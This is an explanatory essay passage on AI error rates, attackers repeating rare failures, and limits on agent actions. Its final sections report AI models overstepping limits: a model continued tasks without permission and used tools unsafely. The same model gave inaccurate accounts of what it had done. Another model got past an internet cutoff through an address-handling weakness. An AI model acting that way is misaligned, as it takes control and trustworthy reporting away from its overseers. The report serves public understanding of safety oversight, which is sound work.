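A person who trusts the system to be accurate can work out from this that the program will never print "error", but the system has to leave that question unanswered. This limit does not affect rules such as addition or a shipping tariff, for which a simple program can compute every answer.

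### The cost of rare errors

If a model makes one error per million questions, a user who asks ten questions a day will wait an average of about 270 years for a mistake. The same model makes 1,000 mistakes a day if it answers a billion questions a day.

Whether 1,000 mistakes matter depends on how they combine. If each one overcharges or undercharges a customer by $1 at random, most cancel out, and the company's total for the day is typically off by about $32. If they are all overcharges, the total is off by $1,000. If they always affect the same kind of purchase, the same customers may pay too much every time. Taking a majority vote across several runs will not help if every run makes the same mistake.

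A low average error rate is not enough when some mistakes are very harmful. If one in a million wrong answers caused a disaster, a model that gave 1,000 wrong answers a day would cause a disaster about every 2.7 years. György and colleagues argue that exactness becomes a safety concern as societies let AI systems act more independently, because even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic.

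One objection to requiring exact learning is that most of the distributions on which it demands correctness will never occur. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) raises a similar objection to a claimed proof that machine learning cannot feasibly produce human-like AI. The proof assumes that the distribution of situations and human responses can be arbitrary, but the real distribution may have a structure that makes it easier to learn.

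An attacker, however, chooses which inputs a system receives. If a refund system overpays on one request in a million, someone sending random requests will need about a million attempts to find such a request, but can then send it repeatedly, and the system will overpay every time.

The company could also protect itself without exactness, by capping refunds or having an employee review repeated requests. As *Correctness, confidence, and context* points out, it sometimes costs less to detect and fix a problem than to prevent it. Fixing problems afterward works for refunds, which a company may be able to recover, but not for irreversible harm. György and colleagues hope that aiming for no errors will spare designers from deciding which errors are acceptable. As long as systems make errors, though, designers have to decide which ones to fix first and which uses are too dangerous.

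### Limits on what an agent may do

A company that lets an AI agent act on its own may want the agent to stay within its authorization in every situation. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorization. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorization (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, or failed to report accurately what it had done.

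This case shows that a developer may refuse to release a capable model because of how it behaves in some of its tests. It concerns obedience to instructions rather than deduction, so it is not evidence about whether the model can follow a mathematical rule.

OpenAI does not seem to have required perfect obedience. Jain said that safety and alignment involve a trade-off. Mint reports that the model had become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, so the company had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. On November 17, OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

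Restrictions outside the model, such as cutting off the internet, do not depend on the model following instructions, but they can also have gaps. On September 20, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline exploited a weakness in the handling of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.
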